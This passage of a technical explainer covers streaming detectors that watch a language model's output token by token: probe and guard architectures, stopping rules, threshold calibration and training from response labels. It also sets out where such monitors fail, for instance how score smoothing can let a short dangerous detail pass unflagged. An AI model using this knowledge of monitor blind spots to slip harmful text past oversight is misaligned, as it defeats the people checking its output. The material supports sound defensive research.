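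The recurrent network takes in 514 numbers per token: 256 from compressing the current hidden state, 256 from compressing the average hidden state of the assigned concept, the concept's harmfulness score, and a measure of how common the concept is. The network's memory holds 64 numbers in five of the six combinations of model and dataset that Garg and colleagues tested, and 256 in the sixth. It starts at zero and updates only on response tokens, although their hidden states still reflect the prompt. At each token, the network produces a hazard score, which TRACE adds to a cumulative risk.

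The part that transforms hidden states before the codebook lookup has 16.8 million parameters, the detector usually has 2.2 million, and the codebook holds 3.3 million numbers. Learning the codebook takes a network of 604 million parameters, which uses the assigned vectors to reconstruct hidden states four layers further up. Garg and colleagues discard most of it after training.

To measure how much the concepts contribute, they trained the detector with each input separately. The table gives Streaming F1 on Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from WildGuard and S-Eval, another safety collection.

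| Input to the recurrent network | WildGuard | S-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state only | 0.844 | 0.934 |
| Concept only | 0.795 | 0.916 |
| Both | 0.837 | 0.935 |

The concepts add almost nothing to accuracy. A version that used only the hidden state would need no codebook and about 1.1 million parameters. The codebook is meant to record what the detector encountered, and TRACE also uses it to edit hidden states and steer the model away from harmful text.

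An engineer investigating an alarm would often be able to read only a small part of the record, because many concepts have no agreed name. Garg and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite name the concepts from examples, and repeated runs gave consistent names for 422 of the 796 concepts common enough to test. In harmful answers that TRACE correctly detected, concepts without an agreed name made up about 76 per cent of the recorded sequence up to the alarm, and concepts labeled harmful made up about 6 per cent.

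### ADTGuard's changing choice of layers

ADTGuard, the detector by Wei and colleagues, chooses which four layers to read at each token, while the other detectors read the same layers throughout an answer. The language model still computes all of its layers, so this choice reduces only the detector's work.

A small component called the router chooses which layers to use. Its inputs are a summary of the prompt and the response tokens as they enter the first layer. An attention block combines these into a short list of numbers describing the prefix. The router compares this list with a learned key for each layer, selects the four layers that match best, and converts their match scores into weights that add up to 1. If the four scores were 2, 1, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07.

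ADTGuard then runs two recurrent networks. The first goes through the four chosen layers from shallow to deep and starts again from zero at each token. The second takes the weighted average of the four compressed hidden states and carries its memory from token to token, starting from the prompt summary. Both are state-space models. For a single channel with input x, the memory m follows the rule

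m(t) = e^(ΔA) · m(t − 1) + Δ · B · x(t).

A is a learned number, while the network computes B and the step size Δ from the current input. If A is −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90 per cent of the old memory and a step size of 2 keeps 14 per cent. The step size is therefore similar to Kelp's update gate. The network that runs through the layers adjusts the step size of the one that runs through time, so the layers' contents at one token affect how quickly the memory changes. The network that runs through time produces the score. ADTGuard has 15.6 million parameters, somewhat fewer than Kelp.

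During training on Qwen3-8B, layers 20 to 22 accounted for 73 per cent of the router's choices. The exact set of layers it chose still changed from one token to the next 41 per cent of the time in unsafe responses and 51 per cent of the time in safe ones. Some of these changes may be noise, because Wei and colleagues recorded them while randomly switching off parts of the detector, a standard training technique.

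The evidence that the router improves detection is weak. When Wei and colleagues added it to a detector without memory, Response F1 rose from 87.3 to 88.1, but Streaming F1 stayed at 86.1. In the full detector, Streaming F1 was 91.9 with one chosen layer, 93.6 with four and 93.2 with nine. Reading several layers helps, but these results don't show that the choice of layers has to change from token to token. A more direct test would give the full detector four fixed layers, such as layers 20 to 23.

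### Guards that compute their own hidden states

A designer can also start from a guard model that already detects harmful text. NExT-Guard tracks safety-related features inside such a model from token to token. Garg and colleagues say the method relies on a sparse autoencoder and needs no token-level labels.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at once. In a common form, the strength of feature i is

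f_i = max(0, u_i · h + b_i),

where h is the hidden state and u_i and b_i are learned. Each feature also has a direction, and adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths approximately restores h. In TRACE, a token belongs to exactly one concept, whereas here several features can be active together, each with its own strength. One feature might respond to descriptions of weapons and another to refusals.

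NExT-Guard first identifies which of the autoencoder's features are related to safety. As text arrives, the guard computes a hidden state for each new token, the autoencoder converts it into feature strengths, and the method monitors the selected features for signs of harm. This turns the guard into a streaming detector without training a new classifier. The method still needs a trained guard and a trained autoencoder, although an autoencoder can learn from unlabeled text. Computing the selected features adds little work. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, 100 features of the form above have about 410,000 weights, roughly twice as many as the linear probe in the 46-layer example. The main computational load is running the guard itself.

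Qwen3Guard-Stream is a Qwen3 language model trained for streaming detection, with an attached classifier that labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. It stores keys and values for earlier tokens at every layer, which takes far more memory than the small detectors use. It comes in several sizes, including 4 and 8 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token.

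The extra computation allows the whole network to specialize in recognizing harm, whereas a probe uses states that another model computed for choosing its next token. The guard's quality also doesn't depend on the model it watches. In a test by Ant Group's researchers, two models wrote their own answers to prompts from three safety benchmarks, and four detectors judged the answers. On the larger model, Ling-3.0-flash, SingProbe had an average F1 of 0.65, against 0.52 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B. On the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny, SingProbe fell to 0.47 and Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B stayed at 0.52. These figures are approximate because each detector was scored against the majority vote of the other three, so the labels differed slightly between detectors.

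The guard computes its own states, however, so it cannot use what the writing model represents internally but has not yet put into words. Wei and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They compared ADTGuard, reading the base version of Qwen3-8B, with their adapted Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B. When Qwen3-8B answered the WildGuard prompts, ADTGuard's Streaming F1 was 85.9, about 5 points above Qwen3Guard's. On WildGuard's original responses, which came from other sources, Qwen3Guard led by 78.3 to 73.9. This reversal is weak evidence at best, because the two tests also used different labels and Qwen3Guard checked only every tenth token in the first. On the remaining three datasets, ADTGuard led by less than one point.

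The intrinsic monitor, SingProbe, had a larger lead on Ant Group's streaming benchmark, SingStreamBench, where it reached a T-AUC of 0.960 and the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream reached 0.890. On FineHarm, which other researchers built, both scored 0.955. Some of the lead on SingStreamBench may come from similarities in labeling, since the language model Kimi-K2.6 helped label both that benchmark and SingProbe's training data.

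A small probe and a separate guard also tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less with a guard's scores than two guards' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 guard caught more attacks than using either alone.

### What memory adds and what it risks

Wei and colleagues come closest to measuring how much memory helps. They started with a neural network that scored each token separately, replaced it with ADTGuard's two recurrent networks, and then improved the token-level targets used in training. All three versions in the table use the router, and the scores are for Qwen3-8B's answers to S-Eval prompts.

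| Version | Response F1 | Streaming F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each token scored separately | 88.1 | 86.1 |
| With recurrent networks | 92.8 | 87.5 |
| With recurrent networks and better targets | 93.6 | 93.6 |

The recurrent networks raised Response F1 by almost 5 points but Streaming F1 by only 1.4. Response F1 depends on the last token, so a detector without memory can miss a harmful answer that ends with a harmless remark. Under Streaming F1 a single alarm is enough, so the detector doesn't need to retain evidence that has already triggered one. Memory can improve recall here only when no single hidden state is enough to trigger an alarm, but it can also reduce false alarms by using the context around an isolated suspicious token.

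Even the smaller gain of 1.4 points may not come entirely from memory over time, because Wei and colleagues added the network that runs through the layers in the same step. They also used a single random seed, so the gain could partly reflect chance. Better training targets added 6.1 points to Streaming F1, far more than the recurrent networks did. It is unclear whether memory would help as much, or at all, in a detector already trained on the better targets.

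Comparisons between complete detectors don't show whether memory helps either. *Kelp* reports an average Streaming F1 15.61 per cent higher than the best earlier method's, but Kelp introduced a new training method along with its memory. In *SingProbe Technical Report*, the detectors labeled "CC++" and "Kelp" all use SingProbe's attention block and differ only in training, so those results don't compare a linear probe with a recurrent one. Garg and colleagues compared TRACE and Kelp with DiffMean, a memoryless detector that scores each token by its position along the line between the average harmful and average harmless hidden states. DiffMean did much worse, with a Streaming F1 of 0.525 on Qwen3-8B's WildGuard answers, against 0.837 for TRACE. But DiffMean is also cruder than a trained probe, so the gap may not be due to memory.

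Results for the same detector can also vary widely between research groups. On those same WildGuard answers, Kelp had a Streaming F1 of 80.3 in Garg and colleagues' reproduction and 60.1 in Wei and colleagues'. The two groups read different layers and trained Kelp with different settings. This 20-point difference is larger than most of the gains that papers claim for new architectures. ADTGuard's apparent lead over Kelp on this dataset is almost 26 points against the weaker reproduction and less than 6 against the stronger one.

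Memory can also keep a detector's score wrongly high after the text that raised it has passed. Suppose a summary of a crime novel mentions a poison, and the memory's update gate then stays at 0.05. After 20 more tokens, 36 per cent of the mention's effect remains, and it takes about 60 tokens to fall below 5 per cent. With a gate of 0.5, the effect drops to 3 per cent after five tokens, but the effect of real evidence from the previous sentence fades just as fast. Learned gates can reduce this trade-off by adjusting to the text, but how well they do so depends on their training data.

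A detector's starting memory can also cause errors. Kelp and ADTGuard fill it from the prompt, so a dangerous request can make the detector more likely to flag the response before the model has written anything, even if the model then refuses. TRACE starts with an empty memory, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Recurrent detectors may also behave unpredictably on answers longer than those in their training data. Garg and colleagues kept at most 2,048 response tokens for TRACE, and Wei and colleagues limited the prompt and response together to 4,096 tokens. Even within the range that Garg and colleagues tested, TRACE and Kelp both made most of their false alarms on S-Eval in the longest fifth of the safe responses. Memory may not be the cause, since longer responses are checked more times and each check can raise a false alarm. Running a memoryless probe with the same training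 on the same responses would show how much memory adds to the problem.

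## Turning token scores into a decision to stop

A detector scores every token, and after each one the service must decide whether to let the answer continue. If the service stops the answer at the first score to reach a threshold, a single mistaken score can cut off a harmless answer.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a detector stops an answer at the first flagged token and wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, with each error independent of the others. A harmless answer of n tokens then has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of finishing without a false alarm. The detector would cut off about 1 per cent of harmless 100-token answers, 9.5 per cent of 1,000-token answers and 63 per cent of 10,000-token answers. To cut off only 0.1 per cent of 1,000-token answers, it could wrongly flag no more than about one token in a million.

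Real errors are correlated because neighbouring hidden states reflect almost the same text, so whatever misled the detector at one token is usually still there at the next. Errors also cluster by subject. He, Sel and colleagues (*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, 2026) found that probes raise false alarms on harmless expert discussions, because these contain the same technical terms as requests for weapons information. A long answer about toxicology might contain dozens of flagged tokens, while most answers on other subjects contain none.

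This clustering means that the detector cuts off fewer answers. A thousand harmless answers of 1,000 tokens each contain a million tokens, and the detector in the example would wrongly flag about 100 of those tokens. The 100 flags would hit about 95 different answers if they fell at random, but at most five if they came in runs of 20.

Results from Garg and colleagues show both the accumulation and the clustering of false alarms. They tested Kelp on Qwen3-8B's safe answers to WildGuard prompts, with a threshold of 0.5. Kelp wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of the answers when only the last token counted, and 7.5 per cent when any token could raise the alarm. The any-token rate was higher in all six combinations of model and dataset. But if every token had carried an independent 2.6 per cent risk, even a 100-token answer would have had a 93 per cent chance of a false alarm. Correlation between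 errors on different tokens probably explains much of the gap between 7.5 and 93 per cent, although earlier tokens may also have had a lower error rate than the last one.

Because false alarms cluster, an engineer can't work out from a detector's error rate per token how many answers it will interrupt. Clustering also makes false alarms harder to remove, since a rule that ignores isolated errors will still react to a run of 20. The detector is also likely to interrupt the same people repeatedly, such as chemists and doctors.

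### Averaging neighbouring scores

One way to deal with isolated errors is to average the scores of several tokens. Cunningham and colleagues do this during training with a sliding-window mean. With z(t) for the logit at token t and M for the number of tokens in the window, the smoothed logit is

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − M + 1)] / M.

If a 16-token window contains 15 logits of −4 and one of +10, the mean is about −3.1, well below a threshold of 0. The high-scoring token would need a logit above 60 to raise an alarm.

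In live use, Cunningham and colleagues avoid storing the last M logits by using an exponential moving average, the single number that their probe keeps between tokens:

ẑ(t) = γ · z(t) + (1 − γ) · ẑ(t − 1).

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the newest logit counts. TrajGuard's running score has the same form, with a weight of 0.2. He et al. set γ to 0.1 by default, so each token's influence shrinks by a tenth whenever a new token arrives. After 16 more tokens, about 19 per cent of that influence remains, whereas a 16-token window would no longer include the token.

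Both kinds of average delay the alarm, because the harmless tokens before the onset keep pulling the score down. Suppose the logits are −4 until the onset and +3 from then on, and the alarm goes off when the average rises above 0. After n harmful tokens, the mean of a 16-token window is

[3n − 4(16 − n)] / 16 = (7n − 64) / 16,

which first exceeds 0 at n = 10. A moving average with a weight of 0.1 that has settled at −4 reaches 3 − 7 × 0.9ⁿ after n harmful tokens. This is just below 0 at n = 8, so the alarm goes off at the ninth harmful token.

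The wait depends on how harmless the answer looked beforehand and how strong the evidence of harm is.

| Logit before onset | Logit after onset | Harmful tokens needed, 16-token window | Harmful tokens needed, moving average (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +3 | 10 | 9 |
| −8 | +3 | 12 | 13 |
| −4 | +1 | 13 | 16 |

A harmful passage shorter than these figures raises no alarm. This matters little for a long synthesis procedure, but a detector with this much smoothing could miss a single dangerous detail, such as a temperature or a reagent's name, in an otherwise harmless answer.

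Using both averages increases the delay. In the formula that He and colleagues give for live use, the moving average is calculated from window means instead of raw logits. With a 16-token window and a weight of 0.1, the jump from −4 to +3 would not raise an alarm until the 17th harmful token.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how window size affects the share of attacks that succeed at a fixed refusal rate. Fewer attacks succeeded as the window grew from one token to about 16, and more succeeded when it grew well beyond that. Isolated errors affect the probe more when the window is short, and a long window can dilute real evidence.

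The best window size, about 16 tokens, may not carry over to other detectors. Cunningham et al. varied the window used in training but scored the probes with a moving average, so the result mainly concerns how to train a probe. They also counted an attack as blocked if the alarm went off at any point in the answer, even after most of the harmful text. Larger windows were therefore not penalized for slow detection, and a test that penalized delay might favour a smaller one. He et al. also used 16 tokens, but they took the number from Cunningham et al. without retesting it.

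### Requiring several flagged tokens

Another rule flags a response only after two consecutive tokens are judged unsafe. Qwen3Guard-Stream's strict mode uses this rule, according to *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026).

In the burglary answer, a single-token threshold of 0.50 stopped the text too early, at "crime", which scored 0.55. The two-token rule would let the answer continue, because the full stop after "crime" scored only 0.10. It would stop the answer at "back", two tokens after the onset, because "the" and "back" are the first two consecutive tokens to score above 0.50. A single-token rule with a threshold of 0.70 stops the answer at the same token.

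If errors were independent, stopping only when two neighbouring tokens are flagged would almost eliminate false alarms. With one harmless token in 10,000 wrongly flagged, the chance that two given neighbours are both flagged is one in 100 million, so only about one 1,000-token answer in 100,000 would contain such a pair. But if half of all false flags were the start of a longer run, the rule would remove only the other half. It therefore works poorly on a harmless paragraph full of alarming vocabulary, where false flags tend to occur together.

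Requiring the flags to be adjacent also reduces false alarms in long answers. When Li and colleagues tested classifiers on prefixes, they counted unsafe verdicts anywhere in the answer, and such a count grows with length. If errors were independent and occurred at the same rate as before, 26 per cent of harmless 10,000-token answers would contain at least two false flags, but only 0.01 per cent would contain two in a row.

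The two-token rule uses less information than an average. It treats a token just above the threshold the same as one far above it, and a single low score in the middle of a harmful passage resets the count. But it can react by the second harmful token, even if the earlier text looked harmless. TrajGuard combines the two approaches by requiring its moving average to stay at or above the threshold for three tokens.

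### A risk that can only rise

TRACE's rule never forgets. At each token, the detector estimates a hazard q between 0 and 1, and the cumulative risk after t tokens is

R(t) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_t).

This formula gives the chance that at least one of several independent events has happened. Every factor is at most 1, so multiplying by another one never increases the product, and the risk therefore never falls. Garg and colleagues raise the alarm when the risk reaches 0.5.

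The rule can combine weak evidence from distant parts of an answer. A token with a hazard of 0.4 brings the risk to 0.4, which is not enough for an alarm. If another token with a hazard of 0.2 appears 500 tokens later, and the hazards in between are negligible, the risk rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the alarm goes off. By then, a moving average would no longer reflect the first token. The rule could therefore help when an answer spreads harmful instructions over several sections.

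The same property makes long harmless answers look risky. If every token has a hazard of 0.0005, the cumulative risk is about 0.39 after 1,000 tokens and passes 0.5 after 1,386. The detector would then stop the answer even though every token had the same hazard. The cumulative risk stays below 0.5 for 2,048 tokens, the length of the longest responses that Garg and colleagues kept, only if the average hazard is below 0.00034. For a 10,000-token answer, the average must be below 0.00007.

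Training has to push the hazards on harmless text down to these levels. Garg and colleagues choose the initial hazard so that a response of average length has a cumulative risk equal to the share of harmful responses in the training data. If 30 per cent of the responses were harmful and the average length were 500 tokens, the initial hazard would be about 0.0007, and the untrained detector would stop every response longer than about 970 tokens. Training then lowers the final risk of safe responses and raises that of harmful ones. Small leftover hazards could still add up in a response much longer than those in the training data.

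At the lengths Garg and colleagues tested, multiplying hazards did not do clearly worse than taking a running maximum. They compared TRACE with Kelp, which they scored by the highest probability reached so far. That score can't fall either, and Cunningham and colleagues tried a running maximum as a training target. Garg and colleagues set both detectors' thresholds to allow at most 5 per cent false alarms on validation data, then divided the test responses into 30 groups by model, dataset and length. TRACE had a lower false positive rate than Kelp in 11 groups, the same rate in 11 and a higher rate in eight. Both detectors' false alarms were concentrated in long S-Eval responses, so the problem isn't specific to multiplying hazards.

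A service could limit the accumulation by computing the risk over only the most recent few hundred tokens, or by giving older hazards less weight. Either change would make the rule less able to connect distant evidence. Averaging the scores over the whole answer would avoid the steady rise, but it would dilute the high scores from harm that comes late in a long response.

### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

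Under any stopping rule, the threshold determines how often the detector interrupts harmless answers. A threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary because a detector's scores depend on the mix of harmful and harmless examples in its training data. Engineers can instead choose a threshold that meets a target false-alarm rate, a step known as calibration.

Developers run the detector over a large set of harmless conversations, apply the smoothing that the live service will use, and record the highest smoothed score in each response. They then sort these scores and set the threshold so that only the target share of harmless responses reaches it. With 10,000 responses and a target of 0.1 per cent, ten responses reach the threshold.

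Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to a refusal rate of 0.1 per cent on WildChat. WildChat consists of real conversations, and some of the refused ones may have been harmful, so the refusal rate is not strictly a false positive rate.

Calibration has to use whole responses because the service interrupts whole responses. A threshold that only 0.1 per cent of harmless *tokens* reached could still interrupt a large share of long answers. Taking the maximum token score in each real response accounts for the clustering of flags, because multiple flags in the same response count only once.

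The calibration responses also need realistic lengths. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector to interrupt 0.1 per cent of 200-token answers, and the service then writes answers of 2,000 tokens. Each answer now has ten times as many chances for error, so the interruption rate would rise to about 1 per cent if the ten 200-token parts were independent. With a cumulative risk score like TRACE's, it could rise much further, because the score grows with length. Reporting the false alarm rate separately for short and long answers would reveal this problem, which a single average can hide.

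Subject matter can also shift the refusal rate. In tests on live traffic, two of Cunningham and colleagues' systems refused 0.073 and 0.038 per cent of requests, although both had been set to refuse 0.1 per cent on WildChat. Both refused fewer requests than intended, but one refused almost twice as many as the other. A service for biologists might refuse more than intended, because its ordinary traffic resembles the material that misleads probes.

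A strict target also needs a lot of data. If ten of 10,000 calibration responses reach the threshold, the true rate could still be anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.17 per cent. Zibakhsh and colleagues calibrated on 1,703 safe responses, which is enough for targets of 5 and 1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the same set would allow only one false alarm, and the threshold would depend almost entirely on the two or three highest-scoring responses.

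The ToRA paper shows how much a stricter target can reduce detection. It compares three detectors for Qwen3-0.6B on 813 unsafe responses. One is the paper's own system, ToRA, which adds small trainable components to the upper layers of the model that writes the response, so that the same weights can also serve as a guard.

| Detector | Unsafe responses caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
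|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 61.0% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 48.5% |

Each detector lost about 24 percentage points, and the remaining alarms came later. The loss could be even larger at 0.1 per cent, so a detection rate means little without its corresponding false alarm rate.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Calibrating on a sample estimates the false alarm rate, but the true rate may be higher. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studied two ways of choosing a threshold that come with a statistical guarantee. Both use labeled responses and count a false alarm whenever any step of a safe response triggers the detector.

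Conformal risk control guarantees the rate on average. If k of n safe calibration responses trigger a false alarm, the method picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the target rate. With 999 safe responses and a target of 1 per cent, it allows nine false alarms. With a target of 0.1 per cent, it allows none, and with fewer than 999 responses no threshold qualifies. The extra 1 in the formula protects against a lucky sample. Some calibration sets will still produce a threshold that exceeds the target, but across many possible sets the average rate stays within it.

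The stricter method computes an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate and requires that bound to meet the target. With a 95 per cent bound, for example, the procedure produces a threshold that meets the target false alarm rate for at least 95 per cent of possible calibration sets. This method requires more data or yields fewer detections. Supporting a target of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would require about 3,000 safe responses with no false alarms.

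Both methods count each response as one observation, so they don't assume that errors on neighbouring tokens are independent. They do assume that calibration and live responses come from the same distribution. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that this is hard to justify for a deployed model, since users adapt to its answers and updates change its behaviour. Xie recommends tracking such systems over time with change-point detection, which detects when a stream of measurements has shifted. For a streaming detector, a sudden rise in the daily alarm rate could mean that the threshold needs recalibrating or that people have started a new kind of attack.

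### Tests that allow a decision at any time

Statisticians have long studied a similar problem in experiments. An ordinary significance test with a 5 per cent error rate keeps that rate if the researcher checks the data once, at a time fixed in advance. A researcher who checks after every observation and stops at the first significant result has many chances to get a false positive. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, so it stays valid whenever the monitor stops.

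The version that Schirmer and colleagues examined, called the e-valuator, compares two explanations of the scores seen so far:

M(t) = (probability of these scores in an unsafe response) / (probability of these scores in a safe response).

The test raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the largest acceptable chance of ever raising an alarm on a safe response. The threshold is 20 for α = 5 per cent and 1,000 for α = 0.1 per cent.

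As a simplified example, suppose a guard flags 60 per cent of the sentences in unsafe responses and 20 per cent of those in safe ones, and its verdicts are independent. Each flagged sentence multiplies M by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each unflagged sentence multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. M starts at 1, so three flagged sentences in a row bring it to 27, which triggers an alarm at the 5 per cent level. At the 0.1 per cent level, triggering an alarm takes seven in a row.

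The threshold of 1/α works because M averages 1 over safe responses. In the example, a safe sentence multiplies M by 3 with probability 0.2 and by 0.5 with probability 0.8, so the average multiplier is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The average of M can't exceed 1 under any stopping rule. If more than 5 per cent of safe responses ever reached 20, stopping each of them at that moment would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds for responses of any length and for correlated scores, as long as M uses the correct probabilities for the whole sequence.

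In practice, nobody knows those probabilities. The e-valuator estimates them by training a separate classifier for each step, which predicts from the scores so far whether the response is safe. If f is the predicted probability of safety and π is the overall share of safe responses, the estimate of M is

[(1 − f) / f] × [π / (1 − π)].

If 90 per cent of responses are safe and the predicted probability that this one is safe is 0.3, the estimated likelihood ratio is about 21, enough for an alarm at the 5 per cent level. But classifier errors weaken the guarantee, because the estimated ratio may not average 1 over safe responses.

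A second version of the e-valuator computes the estimated ratio on another set of safe responses, records the highest value in each, and sets the threshold from those maximums instead of relying on 1/α, with a margin for sampling error. This is in effect whole-response calibration applied to a more elaborate score.

Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with their two single-threshold methods. One experiment tested whether the monitors caught wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Two others tested whether they caught harmful content. In one of these, Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor scored single answers from FineHarm. In the other, Llama Guard scored multi-turn conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies.

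All the methods kept false alarms within the target, except that the e-valuator with the 1/α threshold exceeded its targets of 5 and 10 per cent on mathematics solutions from a Mistral model. This shows that the theoretical guarantee can fail when the probabilities are estimates. The single-threshold methods caught the most unsafe responses on FineHarm, while the second version of the e-valuator caught the most in the multi-turn conversations. The choice of score had a larger effect than the choice of method, since the monitors caught nearly all harmful answers on FineHarm but less than 80 per cent in the conversations, for which Llama Guard had no special training.

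The single-threshold methods also raised their alarms earlier in all the experiments. Part of that lead may be an artefact, because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the alarm position only over the unsafe responses that each method caught. A method that also catches difficult cases late in the response will therefore look slower. They also measured from the beginning of the response rather than from the onset of harm, so a premature stop counts as a fast detection.

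These results give little reason to prefer a sequential test for stopping individual answers. The e-valuator needs a classifier for every step, which is manageable for a solution with ten steps but awkward for an answer with thousands of tokens, especially since few training responses reach the later positions. A calibrated threshold on a smoothed score doesn't need these classifiers. However, the comparison may not hold for services with very low false alarm targets, because the mathematics experiments used targets from 5 to 50 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, a sequential test's ability to combine weak evidence over many steps could matter more.

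Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold ignores how scores may change systematically with position, for instance if a detector gives less confident scores at the start of an answer. They suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each step. Unlike the e-valuator, their methods can also control missed detections instead of false alarms. An operator could use this to ensure that a lightweight detector misses few harmful answers, and then pass its many alarms to a slower but more accurate guard.

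## Training from one label per response

A stopping rule depends on the detector's scores, which the detector learns to produce from labeled examples. Most training sets have one label for each whole response, because such labels are easy to obtain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write both harmful and harmless answers to each query, so every answer came with a label. *Kelp*, from Alibaba, used the language model Kimi-K2 to label most of its 268,000 responses, after Kimi-K2's labels on a test set matched human judgement 97 per cent of the time.

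But a streaming detector has to score every token, and a response label doesn't say where the harm begins.

### A harmless opening with an unsafe label

The burglary answer opens with seven harmless tokens, "Burglary is a crime. Still,", but the response as a whole is labeled "unsafe". The easiest way to train on this label is to copy it onto all twelve tokens and use binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two-way classification. A loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and training adjusts the detector's weights to reduce it. If p is the predicted probability of harm, the cross-entropy is −log p for a token labeled unsafe and −log(1 − p) for a token labeled safe.

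In the burglary answer, the word "a" has a score of 0.15, which is rightly low because the word is harmless. With the copied label, this score has a loss of 1.90, whereas a score of 0.90 would have a loss of only 0.11, so training pushes the score up.

Safe responses push the score back down if they contain the same text. Cunningham and colleagues describe two responses that share a harmless prefix, after which one becomes harmful and the other doesn't. The detector gives the prefix the same scores in both, because each score depends only on the text so far. If the score at a prefix token is p, the combined loss at that token is −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5.

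More generally, suppose a share π of the training responses with a given prefix are unsafe. The average loss at a token of that prefix is

−π log p − (1 − π) log(1 − p).

The slope of the expected cross-entropy loss, −π/p + (1 − π)/(1 − p), is zero when the detector's prediction p equals π, the probability that the full response will be labeled harmful given the text so far. The detector therefore learns to forecast whether the response will turn out harmful rather than to recognize whether it is already harmful.

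A forecast can be useful, but this one depends on the proportion of harmful responses in the training data. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of safe and harmful responses, while harmful responses are rare in ordinary traffic. The detector could therefore give a common opening a score of 0.5 in a service where that opening almost never leads to harm. Engineers would then have to raise the threshold to avoid stopping harmless responses, and the detector would react later to real harm.

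Another simple option is to train only on the last token, where the response label is most likely to be right. *Kelp* objects that the detector then learns to be right only at the end, and that training does not constrain its earlier scores, even though any one of them can stop the answer.

### Multiple-instance learning

Training from one label per response is a multiple-instance learning problem. Each training example is a "bag" of items, and only the bag has a label. In the standard version, a bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive. Here the response is the bag and its tokens are the items.

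A "safe" label applies to every token in a response, but an "unsafe" label means only that the response contains harm somewhere. A suitable loss should therefore lower every token's score in a safe response but raise only some tokens' scores in an unsafe one.

One solution is to combine the token scores into a probability for the whole response, as TRACE's cumulative risk does, and compare only that probability with the label. Suppose a response has eight harmless tokens, each with a logit of −4, followed by two harmful tokens, each with a logit of +3. The sigmoid gives them probabilities of 0.018 and 0.953, and the cumulative risk at the end is 0.998. With an unsafe label, the loss is only 0.002, even though eight of the ten scores are low. With a safe label, the loss would be 6.24, almost all of it from the two high scores.

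The weakness of this approach is that the detector can learn any clue that reliably separates unsafe responses from safe ones, even if the clue itself is harmless. If every unsafe response in the training data opened with "Sure" and no safe response did, the detector could achieve a low loss by giving that word a high score. It would then raise an alarm before any harmful content appeared.

Well-chosen training data can prevent this, because an opening's score falls only if safe responses share that opening. For *SingProbe Technical Report*, Ant Group's researchers had one model write harmful prompts and another write harmless prompts on the same topics and with much of the same vocabulary. They then collected several responses to each prompt.

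### Carrying the highest score forward

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to read another model's output and predict, at every token, whether the complete output would be harmful. They considered two ways of making that prediction. One uses the token's own probability, σ(z_t), where z_t is the logit at token t. The other uses the cumulative maximum, which is the highest probability so far:

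m(t) = max(σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(z_t)).

The cumulative maximum reflects how a live service works, since the service can't take back a decision to stop.

In an unsafe response, the cumulative maximum removes the penalty on harmless text after the harm but not before it. If the two harmful tokens in the ten-token example come first, the eight harmless tokens after them also get a probability of 0.953. The average loss is then 0.05, compared with 3.22 when the loss is computed from each token's own probability. If the harmful tokens come last, the maximum stays at 0.018 for the first eight tokens, and the average loss is 3.22 with or without the cumulative maximum. In a harmless opening, the cumulative maximum only changes which score training pushes up, from each token's own score to the highest score so far.

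Using the cumulative maximum also makes false alarms add more to the training loss. Suppose the first token of a safe ten-token response has a logit of +3 and the others have −4. The average loss is 0.32 if each token uses its own probability and 3.05 if each uses the cumulative maximum, because the first token's high probability carries over to every later token.

Sharma and colleagues found that the cumulative maximum improved performance. However, the loss at each position corrects only the highest-scoring token up to that point, which can make training unstable. They therefore blended the two predictions:

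p(t) = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · m(t).

The blending weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Early in training, the loss corrects every token, and later it comes to match how the service uses the scores. For example, if a response is labeled unsafe and a harmless token with a logit of −4 follows a harmful one with a logit of +3, the harmless token's loss is 4.02 at the start, 0.72 when ω reaches 0.5, and 0.05 when ω reaches 1.

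### Weighting tokens by their own scores

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average. They calculate a loss at every position and give more weight to positions where the detector predicts harm. With z̄ for the logit after smoothing over a sliding window, the weight at position t is

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ),

where the sum runs over all positions s in the response, and the total loss is

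L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)).

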